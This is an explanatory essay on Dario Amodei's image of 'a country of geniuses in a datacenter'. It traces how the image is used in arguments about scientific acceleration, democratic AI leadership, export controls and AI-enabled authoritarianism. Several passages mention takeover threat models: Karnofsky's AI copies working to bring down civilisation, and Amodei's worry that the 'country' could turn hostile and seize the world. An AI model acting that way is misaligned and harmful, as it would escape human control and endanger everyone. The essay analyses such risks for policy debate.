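# "A country of geniuses in a datacenter": what the image claims and how it is used in arguments about AI risk and policy

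## What the phrase means and where it came from

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, coined the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in an October 2024 essay about the good that powerful AI could do. The geniuses are millions of copies of one AI model that outdoes the best human experts, and the datacenter is the building full of computers that runs them. Amodei and others have since used the phrase to argue that democracies must build such systems before their rivals do, that governments should restrict sales of advanced chips, and that people could lose control of AI altogether. Critics doubt that a set of running programs resembles a nation closely enough to support these conclusions.

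The essay is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Arena Magazine noted that the title comes from a poem by Richard Brautigan. Amodei explained that people often took him for a pessimist because he talked so much about risk, and that he wanted to sketch a world in which everything goes right. He covered five areas: physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. His forecasts, such as 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, start from the arrival of "powerful AI", so he had to define what would count as arrival.

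"Powerful AI" is Amodei's own term. He finds the usual one, artificial general intelligence (AGI), imprecise and too full of science fiction and hype. Arena Magazine's writer remarked that other people might call the same thing AGI, or even artificial superintelligence. Those two labels normally mean quite different levels of ability (roughly human and far beyond human), so it is reasonable to want a definition instead of a label.

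### The six properties

Amodei had in mind something like today's large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text and then train further to follow instructions. He left room for a different design, or for several models working together. Whatever its form, the system has these properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove theorems that nobody has yet proved, write extremely good novels and produce difficult software from scratch. By intelligence Amodei means a general ability to solve problems, and he set aside the dispute over whether that is one ability or several. The breadth is as demanding as the height, since few laureates in chemistry could also write the novel.

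2. It has every channel that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments, and give instructions to people or take instructions from them, again with more skill than the most capable humans. A system that could only answer questions would fail here, however good the answers.

3. It works alone for long stretches. Someone gives it a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it goes off and does the task as a good employee would, asking for clarification when it needs to.

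4. It has no body. It can still operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and Amodei thought it could in theory design new ones for its own use.

5. The computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, and the model takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The physical world, or slow software, may hold it up.

6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or join forces on one, in the way that people collaborate. Some groups of copies might have extra training for particular jobs.

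The speed figure describes the AI of 2024, so it is less speculative than it looks. Amodei estimated in a footnote that existing models read a page in a couple of seconds and wrote one in about twenty. Larger models tend to run more slowly, but faster chips had roughly offset this up to that point. A year of desk work takes a little over five weeks at ten times human speed and less than four days at a hundred times. The speedup applies only to reading, thinking and typing, and not to physical processes such as the growth of a bacterial culture.

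### How one model becomes a population

One model can become millions of workers because of how companies build these systems. In training, developers run enormous amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. When training ends, the weights are a large computer file, and anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference.

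A copy, or instance, is one running session of the model. All copies use the same weights and differ only in their task and the input they have received since they started. Adding another copy therefore requires chips and electricity but no further training.

Training a model also takes far more computing power than running a single copy of it. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk on his blog Cold Takes, compares this to Windows, which Microsoft spent a great deal to develop but which costs one user very little to run. A company that has just finished training a model can therefore switch its huge stock of chips to running copies of it. This is the reason for the "millions" in the definition, although the true number depends on how much computing power each copy uses.

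The population of such a country would be unusual. A human country needs decades to raise and educate its experts, whereas the copies would all have the same training and could start work soon after it finished. Their number would fall just as abruptly if the owner used the chips for something else. A thief who took the weights could start the same population elsewhere, given the hardware.

### What the words cover and what they leave out

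"Geniuses" stands for the first property, ability above a Nobel laureate's. "Country" stands for the large number of copies and their ability to divide up work or collaborate on it. "In a datacenter" covers the lack of a body and the shared hardware. No word in the phrase refers to the remote worker's tools or the long unsupervised tasks, but most readers will assume them, since a human genius can use a telephone and finish a project.

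The phrase leaves out speed. Someone who knew only it would picture brilliant people thinking at a normal pace, and would underestimate the speed in Amodei's definition by at least a factor of ten.

In other respects, the phrase suggests more than the definition contains. A country has a government, laws, and citizens with their own aims and loyalties. Amodei's six properties are all abilities, which the copies would have whatever their goals. In the 2024 essay, he mostly made assumptions about those goals. He wrote that an aligned AI, one whose aims fit human intentions, would not want to break laws or harm people, and that if the AI were unaligned, the discussion would return to risks.

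The definition also leaves open who owns the datacenter and decides what the copies work on, which could be a company, an elected government or a dictator. In his discussion of limits, Amodei treats law as an outside constraint that slows the geniuses down, as the rules on clinical trials do. He does not settle whether the copies would have legal standing, or who would be responsible for harm that one of them did.

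These gaps explain how one phrase can serve such different arguments. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, in a later essay, worried among other things that the "country" might turn hostile and take over the world by itself, or might help an existing bad actor. The copies have the same abilities in both cases, but they serve their own goals in the first and the bad actor's in the second.

Commentators have also added features to the image. Quartz described the copies as "coordinating flawlessly", but Amodei had claimed only that they could work together as humans do. The difference is large because a population that acts as a single body is far more formidable than a population of talented individuals.

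### Forerunners

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already named the main elements in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to the definition Pablo quotes in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Speed superintelligence*. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's view that it does best on tasks that can be divided among many minds working at once, and that it improves with more members or better organisation. Bostrom also described a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual tasks that are beyond humans in practice.

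Amodei's image combines speed with collective size. It places less emphasis on quality, since the standard is still a human expert, though one better than any alive today and expert in nearly everything. Extra copies, however brilliant, add little to a task that can't be divided into parallel parts. The word "country" obscures this limit, but the comparison with Bostrom makes it clear.

A closer precedent is Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), which already based its argument on a population of AI copies. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimated the computing power needed to train and run a human-level AI. He supposed that such a system would appear around 2036 and could do more or less anything a person could do remotely from a computer. On Cotra's estimates, the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred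 million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He called this a starting point because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the same chips.

Karnofsky's population is larger than the country of geniuses, and its members need only the skills of well-paid human professionals. He assumed only that level of skill so that his argument would still work for readers who did not believe in superintelligence. He also meant it as a warning, and compared the AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview published a year later,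 has a section headed "AI population explosion".

The image of a foreign population of artificial minds was used to illustrate danger before Amodei used it to describe progress. It is unclear whether he had Karnofsky in mind, since he names neither Karnofsky nor Bostrom in his essay's footnotes.

### From a workforce to a state

In his 2024 essay, Amodei treats the "country" mainly as a workforce and asks how fast it could solve problems. Four months later, Anthropic used the image of a state instead, in its statement on the AI Action Summit in Paris, an international meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Anthropic wrote that AI's capabilities would soon be best thought of as "an entirely new state" of highly intelligent people arriving on the world stage, and that this might happen by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. Yang (2025), in *Anthropic's CEO believes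 humans will soon create a "nation of geniuses"*, reported the statement on 14 February as Amodei's view.

Picturing AI as a new state rather than a workforce shifts attention from output to foreign policy, and the statement began there. Its first demand was that democracies lead in AI and that authoritarian countries not use it for military dominance, with closer control over chips and the equipment for making them. The second demand concerned security, since terrorists or other groups might misuse AI to make weapons, and AI systems might act dangerously on their own. Anthropic wanted governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and to help measure such risks, with outside evaluators taking part. The phrase itself returned only in the third demand, which was about jobs. The statement said that a country of geniuses could bring the largest change to the global labour market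 in human history, so governments should start measuring the effects and eventually make sure that everyone shares in the gains. It called the summit a missed opportunity on all three issues.

The definition had not changed to justify the new comparison. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated the six properties almost word for word but used them very differently. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called it a sequel to the earlier essay, written to jar people and set out the risks. In it, Amodei asked how a national security adviser should respond if such a country suddenly appeared. Quartz counted the phrase twelve times and thought the whole essay read like a threat assessment.

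By June 2026, Amodei was using the phrase as a kind of deadline. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that AI could go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses in the years it can take Congress to act. He wanted binding rules before that happened, including compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and strong protection for their weights. The Decoder saw Cold War logic in the essay's proposed alliance of democracies.

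Amodei has shifted his emphasis from benefits to security more than he has changed his mind. His optimistic 2024 essay already included a plan for a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI. In February 2026, a few weeks after his gravest warnings, AI Spectrum India quoted him telling a summit in New Delhi that the world was "increasingly close to a country of geniuses". Business Today's *AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence In 'Few Years'* (2026) reports that he talked about curing diseases and lifting billions of people out of poverty, along with some cautions. His emphasis seems to depend about as much on the audience as on the year. His estimates of when powerful AI might arrive have changed rather little. In 2024, the earliest date he gave was 2026, and in June 2026 he thought it likely within another year or two if existing trends held.

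| Date | Where Amodei used the phrase | What he used it for | When he expected powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Faster progress in health, prosperity and governance | Perhaps as early as 2026 |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement (Anthropic) | A new state on the world stage; democratic lead, security, jobs | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
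| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | A threat to national security | Within a year or two, as Axios reported |
| February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit (Business Today) | Cures, farming and poverty, with cautions | Within a few years |
| June 2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Binding tests of models and protection of weights | Likely in a year or two, if trends continue |

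## The case that it would speed up science and prosperity

In his 2024 essay, Amodei argues that a country of geniuses would speed up progress but wouldn't transform the world within seconds or days. He doesn't expect superior intelligence to build on itself and solve every scientific and engineering problem almost at once, because hardware takes time to build and biological experiments take time to run. He also rejects the view that powerful AI would have almost no effect because a shortage of data or the slowness of society already limits progress. He doesn't think this second view is crazy, and he notes that the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias have raised it as a serious concern. But he can think of hundreds of problems, some of them social, on which a large group of very smart people would make drastically faster progress, especially if they could also act on their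 conclusions.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei expects the truth to vary from task to task, and he uses the economic concept of marginal returns to work out where intelligence would matter most. The marginal return to a factor of production, such as labour, land or capital, is the extra output from adding a bit more of it while everything else stays the same. In his example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He wants people to ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Proving a theorem needs little except thought, so the return to intelligence should be high. The return should be lower for finding out whether a drug prevents dementia, because that requires waiting for the patients to grow old.

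Amodei lists five things that could hold up even a very intelligent system. One is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, people take time to reply, and science often needs a series of experiments, each building on the last. A project such as a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot shorten. A second limit is the need for data. Particle physicists already have many ingenious theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

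The third limit, intrinsic complexity, comes from systems that nobody can predict far ahead. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. The fourth limit is constraints from humans, including laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. The last limit is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which restricts how much computing can fit into a given space.

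Some of these limits can loosen with time. Clever researchers might learn from cells in a dish instead of live animals, or build instruments to collect the missing data. They might also improve clinical trials, or help to set up jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. Amodei therefore expects these limits to constrain intelligence heavily at first and less as researchers find ways around them, although physical laws will never change. His forecasts depend on how fast, and in what order, the limits loosen.

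The same reasoning explains why Amodei doesn't expect an intelligence explosion. He thinks powerful AI will probably help build still more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because experiments and other outside factors will set the pace. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, quoted in the forum thread *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at such work than 100 million geniuses. A reader in another thread, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objected that he seems to assume five to ten years of AIs only slightly smarter than the smartest humans, without saying why progress should stop there. Someone replied by citing his footnote on self-improvement. That reply is fair where experiments are the bottleneck, but weaker for mathematics or software, which involve little waiting.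 A much smarter system might also find ways around the limits that a merely brilliant one would miss.

### Why biology could move ten times faster

Biology is a hard test for the argument because at least three of the limits apply to it at once. Growing cells takes days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and human studies can take decades. Biological data are abundant but rarely clean. Amodei, who once worked on methods for measuring proteins, recalls that even very large datasets left out which cells the proteins came from and what stage of life those cells were in. The body's chemistry is also so interconnected that it is hard to change one part and predict the result. Many biologists have concluded that AI can help them analyse their data but can't improve its quality.

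He answers that this view treats AI as a tool for analysis, whereas powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist". It would choose the questions, design the experiments, and run them through laboratory robots or by instructing human staff, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. It would also invent new methods, and his case rests mainly on these. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery of this kind a year, usually a tool for measuring living systems or intervening in them precisely, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. Examples are CRISPR (which edits genes in living organisms), genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and optogenetics (which makes a nerve cell fire when light shines on it). Such tools matter because they overcome the complexity and bad data that slow other researchers.

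Amodei thinks that many more talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, for three reasons:

- A tiny number of people make them, and often the same people do it repeatedly. This suggests skill. If discovery were a matter of luck or of long experiments, the successes would be more widely spread.
- Many come years later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could serve as a general gene editor.
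- The successful projects are often small, or began as afterthoughts, so ingenuity seems to count for more than money.

He adds that most of these discoveries probably don't depend on one another, so that many teams could pursue them at once.

These reasons are sensible, but the evidence for each has another possible explanation. Scientists who have made one famous discovery find it easier to get funds, staff and equipment for the next. Discoveries that seem to have come late look obvious partly because we know how they turned out. Amodei's example of mRNA vaccines, which other scientists did not support for years, suggests that science sometimes lacked willing backers rather than ideas. More geniuses would help with that only if they controlled the laboratories and the money, or were very persuasive.

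Amodei bases his forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century", on a tenfold increase in the rate of discovery. The forecast depends heavily on whether faster discovery of tools speeds up the rest of the field. If the big discoveries drive half of progress and only they speed up tenfold, the field moves five and a half times as fast, which gives 55 years of progress in ten. Reaching 100 years requires the other half to speed up tenfold too. Amodei believes it would, because he thinks nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the tools.

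He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, yet open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10. The two positions are consistent because he distinguishes how long each project takes from how many can run at once. If a treatment needs five successive rounds of experiments that each take a year, adding copies of the AI cannot finish it in less than five years. But enough copies, with enough laboratories, could develop a thousand treatments in that time. Better experimental design might also reduce the number of rounds.

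Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows clinical trials, but he blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects. Detecting a small benefit takes a large trial, because halving the effect generally quadruples the number of patients needed. A drug that works extremely well needs fewer patients and can qualify for faster approval. The mRNA vaccines against COVID were approved in nine months, and he thinks about two months would arguably have been enough. A delay of roughly a year for each drug, with a few attempts at each, would fit into his timetable.

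### What he predicts, and how firmly

Amodei admits that he used no rigorous method to make his list of medical advances and that its details will almost certainly prove wrong. He intends the list to convey how radical the change could be.

| Area | Forecast for the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | Amodei's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Drug-resistant strains may hold out, and eradication everywhere depends on reducing poverty |
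| Cancer | Cases and deaths down by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may well persist |
| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and a successor to CRISPR may cure most of the rest | Conditions affecting cells throughout the body may be the last to go |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Lifespan | Doubles to about 150 years | Nobody may know within the period whether it has worked |
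| Mental illness | Cures for most conditions, including depression and schizophrenia | Conditions rooted in brain structure, such as psychopathy, are harder |
| Health in poor countries | Perhaps half of the benefits reach even the poorest | This requires a huge effort from charities and governments |
| Growth in poor countries | 20% a year | A "dream scenario", not what happens by default |

Several of the forecasts compress a past trend into less time. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. Over a century that compounds to a fall of about 87%, so Amodei's forecast of a 95% fall requires the compressed century to bring somewhat more progress than the trend would. The past trend is weaker support for the lifespan forecast. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 years to 75, but Amodei acknowledges that this came mostly from preventing early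 deaths, often in childhood. Slowing ageing is a different problem. His better evidence is that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years.

He applies the same reasoning to the brain and adds that artificial neural networks are much easier to experiment on than animal brains. Neuroscientists have already found in mice a computational mechanism that researchers first discovered in AI systems. He expects progress from drugs and genetics, finer measurement of nerve cells, this kind of computational work, and better behavioural therapy.

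Amodei is less confident about reducing poverty than about advancing medicine, because intelligence helps a great deal in inventing treatments, but people limit what it can achieve in an economy. Corruption also causes poverty, which in turn leads to more corruption. He doubts that an AI could centrally plan an economy, and doesn't think governments should let it try. He is most hopeful about distributing health care, because top-down campaigns have already eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio. A malaria vaccine that people need only once would be far easier to deliver than treatment for every infection.

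His precedent for economic growth is East Asia, where several countries grew by about 10% a year for decades after their governments made a few good decisions. He supposes that AI advisers might match this, and that the natural spread of new technology might add another 10%. He thinks this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person within 5 to 10 years. At 20% a year, the region's roughly $2,000 per person would grow to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, which is close to China's level. Even this dream scenario would therefore take the whole decade, and population growth would make it take longer. He also worries that some people will refuse the new technologies and fall further behind, although he expects most of them to change their minds.

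### The forecast since 2024

Amodei still makes the prediction, but not always with its reservations. In a video for investors, released on 10 November 2026 before Anthropic's shares went on sale, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and that he thought this would take less than a decade. In that statement he leaves out the rare cancers and irreversible brain damage mentioned in his 2024 essay, and he seems to count the decade from now instead of from when powerful AI arrives. Financial Express' *Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past* also reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has spoken of possible cures for all diseases within ten years.

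He was more careful nine days later, when the shares began trading. BusinessToday's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* quotes him saying that sufficiently powerful AI, working with humans, "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade". According to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, he said that researchers in drug design, cancer genetics and other fields were using Claude to do work in a fraction of the time it would have taken a few years earlier. He conceded in the same speech that "all we have are early results", and that experiments and trials would still take time. TNW's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* reports that he had gone further before the listing, admitting that AI companies had not delivered on their promises but hoping for "early glimmers in the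 coming months". The speed gains are a company's own account of its product, and faster steps within a project don't yet amount to faster cures. But these early results don't count against the forecast, which concerns systems more capable than those available so far.

### Whether institutions could keep up

A discovery helps nobody until regulators approve it and people can get it. Dean W. Ball made this point in *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, an essay published in Arena Magazine in March 2025, before he took a job advising the White House on AI, which he has since left. He finds the biology argument plausible and likes the question about marginal returns. But he thinks some problems, such as the structure of American health care or the way the Pentagon buys weapons, have low returns to intelligence. People have had good ideas for reforming them for decades but have lacked the political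 will.

Ball's best example concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Powerful AI might design a different drug for every patient, and nobody can run an ordinary clinical trial on a drug that only one person will take. Amodei's point that highly effective drugs need smaller trials does little to solve this. The FDA would presumably have to approve the method of designing the drugs instead of each drug, which would greatly change how it works. Amodei suggests that AI could help improve the trial system. Ball accepts that it could produce many creative proposals, and says that current models are already competent at this, but politicians might not act on them.

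He also fears that badly designed rules would hold back law-abiding users of AI while criminals ignored them. This is true of rules about how people use AI, but less true of rules that make developers build safeguards into their models, since criminals often rely on the same models as everyone else. Ball thinks AI policy should mainly create institutions that can use the technology, with some guardrails. Amodei's partial answer for medicine is that new treatments generally reach patients once approved. His answer for the rest of the economy is weaker, which may be why his forecasts there are much more tentative.

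### Why he wrote it, and what else the geniuses could do

Amodei had usually avoided writing about AI's benefits. He reasoned that markets would deliver many of them anyway, while the risks depended more on what people chose to do. He also thought an AI company praising AI can sound like a propagandist, and he disliked the prophetic and science-fiction tone of much writing on the future. He made an exception because he believes people need something to hope for, and that fear alone is not enough to motivate them. In his January 2026 essay, he found it odd that both enthusiasts for faster AI and advocates of AI safety had failed to offer that hope.

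The abilities that would make the geniuses useful to science would also make them dangerous. A virtual biologist that can order materials and direct laboratory work to develop a vaccine could also create a disease if it had different instructions or goals. One of Amodei's suggestions for ending malaria is to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry it with a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population. He likes this approach because it takes only one or a few central actions instead of a campaign to treat millions of people. That also means that a few people, or a few copies of a model, could alter an entire species. If a century of discoveries arrived in a decade, governments would also have a tenth of the time to deal with each one.

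Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy in the way it would favour health, because both sides in a conflict can use AI, while few people want to protect a disease. He concluded that democracies would have to secure the advantage for themselves.

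## The case that democracies must have it first

The argument for a democratic lead begins in the optimistic essay's chapter on peace and governance. Amodei points out there that people would still be a danger to one another even if AI had reduced disease and poverty. Economic development tends to bring democracy and peace, but not reliably. Twenty years earlier, American policymakers believed that trade would make China more liberal as it grew richer, but China did not liberalize. Many people once thought the internet would weaken dictators, and it may have helped them instead. AI could help them too, since it should improve the propaganda and surveillance they rely on.

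He calls AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that they can set the terms on which it enters the world. He wants to prevent authoritarian states from overpowering democracies and from using AI to abuse their own people. A military lead helps much more with the first aim than with the second, because a government can watch its own citizens even if it can't match a foreign army.

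### The entente strategy

Amodei's "current guess" at how to gain the upper hand is an "entente strategy". An entente is an understanding between friendly states, and the name comes from a paper that the American research institute RAND was about to publish. A coalition of democracies would take these steps:

1. Secure the supply chain for powerful AI, above all chips and the machines that make them.
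2. Scale quickly, which means training larger models on more chips as fast as possible.
3. Block or delay rivals' access to the same chips and machines.
4. Use the resulting AI to gain clear military superiority. He calls this the stick.
5. Offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries if they support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. This is the carrot, and he compares it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries.

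As more countries accept the offer, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated, until they too would be better off accepting it. They would give up competing with the democracies in return for a share of the benefits and not having to fight a stronger enemy. Amodei calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union broke up and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival. He admits that this would take close cooperation between companies and governments, and extraordinarily wise decisions about how to balance incentives and threats.

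A government can accept new medicines without changing how it rules, so the bargain alone might not free anyone from a dictatorship. Amodei relies mostly on information for that. Democracies with better AI could offer news and AI services through channels that a dictator can't technically block. Repressive governments survive partly by keeping people from realising how many others also see through them. He imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia and has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold. He expects a long fight with no guarantee of winning.

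### One country of geniuses or two

In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and cost less to train. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17%. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that limiting China's supply of chips now mattered even more, though DeepSeek's success at low cost might seem to make the limits pointless.

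He thought V3's low training cost was normal. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year. He also placed V3 about a factor of two behind the best American models, which he considered generous to DeepSeek. Together, these estimates would make V3 about eight times cheaper to train than American models developed a year earlier, without any special breakthrough.

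He also argued that lower costs don't lead companies to buy fewer chips. In his illustration, a $10 million model solves 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. If a new technique halves the cost, a company spends the savings on a better model because greater ability is worth so much. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would therefore still take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

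Several American companies would certainly have enough chips by then. Amodei thought only well-enforced export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad) could stop China from getting enough too. In what he called the "bipolar" world, both the US and China have countries of geniuses, and science advances extremely fast in both. He doubted this balance would last, because China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. With its large industrial base, it might then take a commanding lead in everything. In the "unipolar" world, only the US and its allies have such AI, at least for a time, and might be able to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

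In the scenario where both sides have the AI, China's factories help decide the contest, but in the one where only America has it, they hardly seem to matter. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes a related complaint about Amodei's later writing, asking why the abilities of models should be decisive while manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and alliances are treated as secondary. Amodei could reply that a country of geniuses would soon improve factories and weapons as well. But he has argued that physical bottlenecks slow such improvements, so much depends on how large the lead is and how long it lasts.

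In the unipolar world, several American companies would each have their own country of geniuses. The US government would still have to persuade or compel those companies before it could use their models as a national asset.

Amodei wrote in a footnote that he wants to deny China military dominance, not the scientific and medical benefits of AI. When Jordan Schneider asked him in an interview the next month how AI progress could turn into national power, he again began his answer with the country of geniuses. Anthropic has since published two scenarios set in 2028. It holds that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mostly need to avoid wasting it.

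Chinese developers have remained close competitors. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) describes their models as often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. We can't infer from this which of Amodei's two worlds is coming, because his contrast concerns a much more powerful kind of AI and the chips needed to run many copies of it.

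### How a government could use it to seize power

The 2025 essay says little about how better AI would lead to domination. Amodei supplied the details a year later in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He worries about small groups that want to destroy things, but more about large, established actors who want power. Even a weak group can find destruction easy, but seizing power requires becoming stronger than everyone else.

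On repression, he mainly argues that AI would remove a check on dictators, who today need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how cruel they will be. On conquest, he mainly argues that a state whose military owned the only "country of geniuses" would outsmart its opponents at every turn, as in "a war between humans and mice". He names four main routes to power and thinks all of them tend to favour autocracies, although some have legitimate uses.

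| Route | What it could do for whoever controls it | What he would allow democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons | Millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army, or follow every citizen around | Use in defence, with great caution and perhaps oversight from outside the executive |
| Surveillance | AI could break into computers everywhere, read all electronic messages and list the people who disagree with the government, even those who never openly say so | No mass surveillance at home |
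| Propaganda | An AI companion that knows someone for years could shape all of that person's opinions | No mass propaganda at home |
| Strategic advice | A "virtual Bismarck", named after the statesman who unified Germany, could plan diplomacy, war and economic policy, and make the best use of the other three | Use in defence, with close scrutiny and safeguards |

The evidence for these routes varies in strength. Drones already play a large part in the war in Ukraine, although Amodei notes that most of them are not fully autonomous. China has used AI surveillance in its repression of the Uyghurs. The evidence for the propaganda route is weaker. Amodei points to "AI psychosis" and to people who treat a chatbot as a girlfriend. These cases suggest that AI can strongly influence some users, but they fall well short of supporting his claim that better models could essentially brainwash many or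 most people.

Amodei considers the objection that other countries could defend themselves with their own drones, better computer security or ways of making people resistant to propaganda. He answers that such defences would work only with AI of comparable power, so those countries would need a country of geniuses too. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably deter an attacker. Even if several powers balanced one another, each could still crush dissent at home, as the three superstates do in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

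### Who might do it

Amodei ranks the possible culprits by how much they worry him. He puts the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first because China combines AI second only to America's, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He adds that Chinese people are the most likely victims. Democracies with advanced AI are second. They have laws against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a leader might get around those laws. Undemocratic countries that host large datacenters but don't develop leading models are third. Their governments could seize the datacenters and the AI inside. He puts AI companies last and, as the head of one, finds it "somewhat awkward" to include them. They have the models, the expertise and the attention of millions of users, but they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

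The entente strategy would deliberately strengthen two of the four actors, democracies and the companies that supply them. Amodei accepts this, and compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. He says democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

Existing law may not be enough to enforce that rule. In his example, the US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. Until now, nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe and combine them to work out how loyal most citizens were. He would support new civil liberties laws, perhaps a constitutional amendment. He also wants close scrutiny of AI companies and an international taboo under which the worst uses, such as mass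 surveillance with powerful AI, might count as crimes against humanity.

These safeguards are essential to the argument, because a democracy's lead is only as good as the limits on its government. They are also harder to achieve than the lead itself, since a government has an obvious interest in outpacing its rivals but much less in restricting itself.

### Why China and America shouldn't both have one

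In a February 2026 interview for his podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why both countries shouldn't have a country of geniuses.

Amodei gave two reasons concerning war. First, if attack turns out to be much easier than defence, either side could destroy everything. Second, if neither side knows whose AI would win, both might expect to win. When each believes it has a 90% chance of victory, at least one is badly mistaken, and a fight becomes much more likely. He thought the nuclear balance was more stable.

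Patel objected that this was a general argument against letting AI spread at all. Amodei replied that AI would spread eventually, but that the starting conditions matter. He expects that countries will at some point have to negotiate rules for a world with powerful AI, and he wants democracies to be in the stronger position when they do. He said he would prefer a coalition to the US alone, and that those in the lead shouldn't simply dictate the rules.

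Patel doubted that there would be any such moment. Three years earlier, he had asked Amodei questions that assumed a decisive turning point two or three years away. Instead, AI had kept improving and gaining users. Amodei agreed that progress would be smooth but thought its effects might not be. For example, a country might reach a level at which it could see into every computer system whose owner lacked an equally strong defence. He didn't know whether there would be one critical moment, several, or a longer window. His uncertainty is reasonable, but it makes the strategy harder to plan because nobody can say when the lead has to be largest.

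They also discussed a stronger version of Amodei's position, which he had raised in January, that people can no longer accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. Patel took this to mean that the CCP could not continue to exist. Amodei said he had been exploring the view without necessarily endorsing it. A promise to overthrow every authoritarian government would give those governments reason to act at once, which could cause instability. He hoped that dictatorship might become obsolete, as feudalism did with industrialization. Patel asked why democracy might not become obsolete instead, and Amodei conceded that it could go either way.

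Patel's best challenge was historical. He thought America had been right to engage with China in the 1970s and 1980s because more than a billion people became much better off, even though the state stayed authoritarian. North Korea shows what isolation can look like, and he could imagine its government staying in power with AI much worse than everyone else's. If he's right, keeping the best chips from a dictator might prevent conquest but do little for the people the dictator rules.

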